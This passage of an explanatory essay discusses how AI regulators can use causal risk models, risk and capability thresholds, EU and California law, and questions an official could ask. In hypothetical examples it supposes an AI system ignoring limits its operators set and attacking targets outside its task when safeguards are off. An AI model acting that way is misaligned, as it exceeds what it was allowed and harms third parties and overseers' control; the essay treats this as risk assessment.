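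Modellers can reply that formulas don't always need such data. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that crude formulas that gave each relevant factor equal weight often beat experts too. Part of the advantage seems to come from consistency, because people weigh the same facts differently on different days. A causal model should bring some of that benefit by making the regulator treat two developers alike. But the researchers in Dawes's examples already knew which factors mattered and in which direction, and they could check the results. With AI, the staff aren't sure whether a delay raises or lowers the risk.

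A person may also know something relevant that the formula leaves out. Paul Meehl, who started this line of research, gave the example of a formula that accurately predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Someone who learns that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, if the developer's head of safety resigned the day before the board's vote, the regulator would be foolish to wait for the staff to add a node to the model before considering it. The danger is that officials who want a particular answer will see such exceptions everywhere. To limit this, the regulator could let the board depart from the model's recommendation only if it gives a written reason that it would also apply to the next developer.

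The realistic alternative to a model is a careful written case with objections and replies, which is better than a hunch. It can record context that a diagram loses, but it is worse at showing that the chance of two 10% risks both occurring may be 1% or 2%, depending on whether the same pressure causes both. The regulator would do best to have both the model and the written case, and to investigate when their conclusions differ.

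### Legal duties and risk thresholds

Two of the main laws on advanced AI require developers to analyse catastrophic risks, but neither requires a probability. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that follow the Code agree to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm and to estimate its likelihood and severity, using methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define this phrase and that experts don't agree on what it means. The estimates may be numbers, rough scores or verbal descriptions. Each company also sets its own tiers for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must define these tiers by what the model can do, but may add risk estimates.

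California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Before releasing a new model, a developer must summarise its assessment and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes. The law sets no probability of such an incident above which a developer has to stop.

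People disagree about how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh examined Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. She found no clear justification for those figures, and warned that a company could argue for a higher number to place its system in a lower risk category. California's financial figure is at least a hundred times lower. Anthropic's 2023 definition also covered only harm that an AI model caused directly, which would exclude a war that grew out of an AI arms race.

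*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares two kinds of limit. A risk threshold might prohibit a system from raising the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold specifies what a system must not be able to do without extra safeguards. The paper argues that risk thresholds are better in principle but too hard to check reliably, so it advises companies to use them to help set capability thresholds and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

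In an example with invented figures, the board decides to tolerate an added risk of 0.5%. Under the staff's model, the added risk is 0.4% for systems that can solve up to 70% of a set of hacking tasks and 1.2% for systems that can solve more. The board sets the capability threshold at 70%, and testers can check in a week whether a system stays within it. The advantage is that the developer knows what limit it has to meet. But the threshold depends on the model, so the board would have to change it if defenders improved or a cheaper method of attack appeared. Developers would also have a reason to train systems to score just under 70%.

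Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, go further in a 2025 paper, arguing that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about how much danger is acceptable, which belong to the public. In their view, talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks has helped justify standards for AI, especially military AI, that are weaker than those societies already apply to nuclear and defence systems. They want AI used in those systems to meet the established standards.

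Their criticism is persuasive about who should decide, because a company that sets its own limit can also revise it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. It is less clear that the old standards would work for general-purpose AI systems. Nobody can yet give such firm guarantees for these systems, so requiring them would in practice ban the systems from the uses in question. That may be right for AI in a weapon or a power station, but it doesn't help much with a public chatbot that somebody might misuse.

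### From a test result to a risk

The safety frameworks AI companies have published for themselves mostly use capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, defined a "critical" level for cybersecurity by what a model could do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Jackson and colleagues object that many such thresholds are too vague to enforce consistently. The phrase "meaningful uplift", which companies use about help with making a biological weapon, describes a real worry but leaves unclear how much help is too much.

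A test result can still be reason enough to act. If a system repeatedly ignored the limits its operators had set, its developer wouldn't need a causal model to postpone the release, any more than an airline needs one to ground a plane with a cracked wing.

A causal model is more useful when the question is how much protection is enough. Suppose testers switch off a system's safeguards and find that in 30% of simulated runs it attacks targets outside its task. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The result is alarming, but 30% isn't the risk from using the system. To estimate that, a modeller would also need to know how often the safeguards fail and how often such an attack would do serious damage outside a simulation. If those chances were 5% and 1%, the risk per task would be

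$$0.3 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.00015,$$

or about 0.015%. Over 1,000 similar, independent tasks it would be about 14%. Without some calculation of this kind, outsiders could see that the developer had added protections but would have no stated level of risk to judge them against.

### Questions for an official

An official who receives a causal risk model could ask the following questions before relying on it. The answers given for the hypothetical regulator are invented, as are her staff's figures.

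1. *What would I do differently if the result changed?* She would license the system instead of delaying it. If no result could change her decision, she shouldn't pay for the model.
2. *Is this a ranking, a check against a limit, or a case for restricting somebody?* It is a case for a restriction, so she needs more than the right order of options.
3. *What happens if I refuse?* A rival may release a less careful system. A model of this developer alone would have answered the wrong question.
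4. *Which input could most easily reverse the recommendation, and who supplied it?* The rival's response could, and the evidence is second-hand. She should ask whether any of the sources would gain from a delay or a release.
5. *What is missing that would matter more under one option?* Accidents during a year of testing are missing. Her staff should say whether these could plausibly add 0.3 percentage points to the risk.
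6. *Who chose the harms and the weights?* The board should have done so, in a meeting with minutes, before it saw the results.
7. *Who outside this office has tried to break the model, and where are the staff's replies?* If nobody has, she should treat the recommendation as a draft.
8. *Could I defend the decision to the developer without quoting the total?* She could say that testers need time to examine specific safeguards, and that the delay will end if the rival moves. If all she could say was that the risk is 1.0%, she wouldn't be ready to decide.
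9. *What would make me reopen this, and who is watching for it?* A launch date from the rival would, and so would a new test result. One named member of staff should have the job of telling her.
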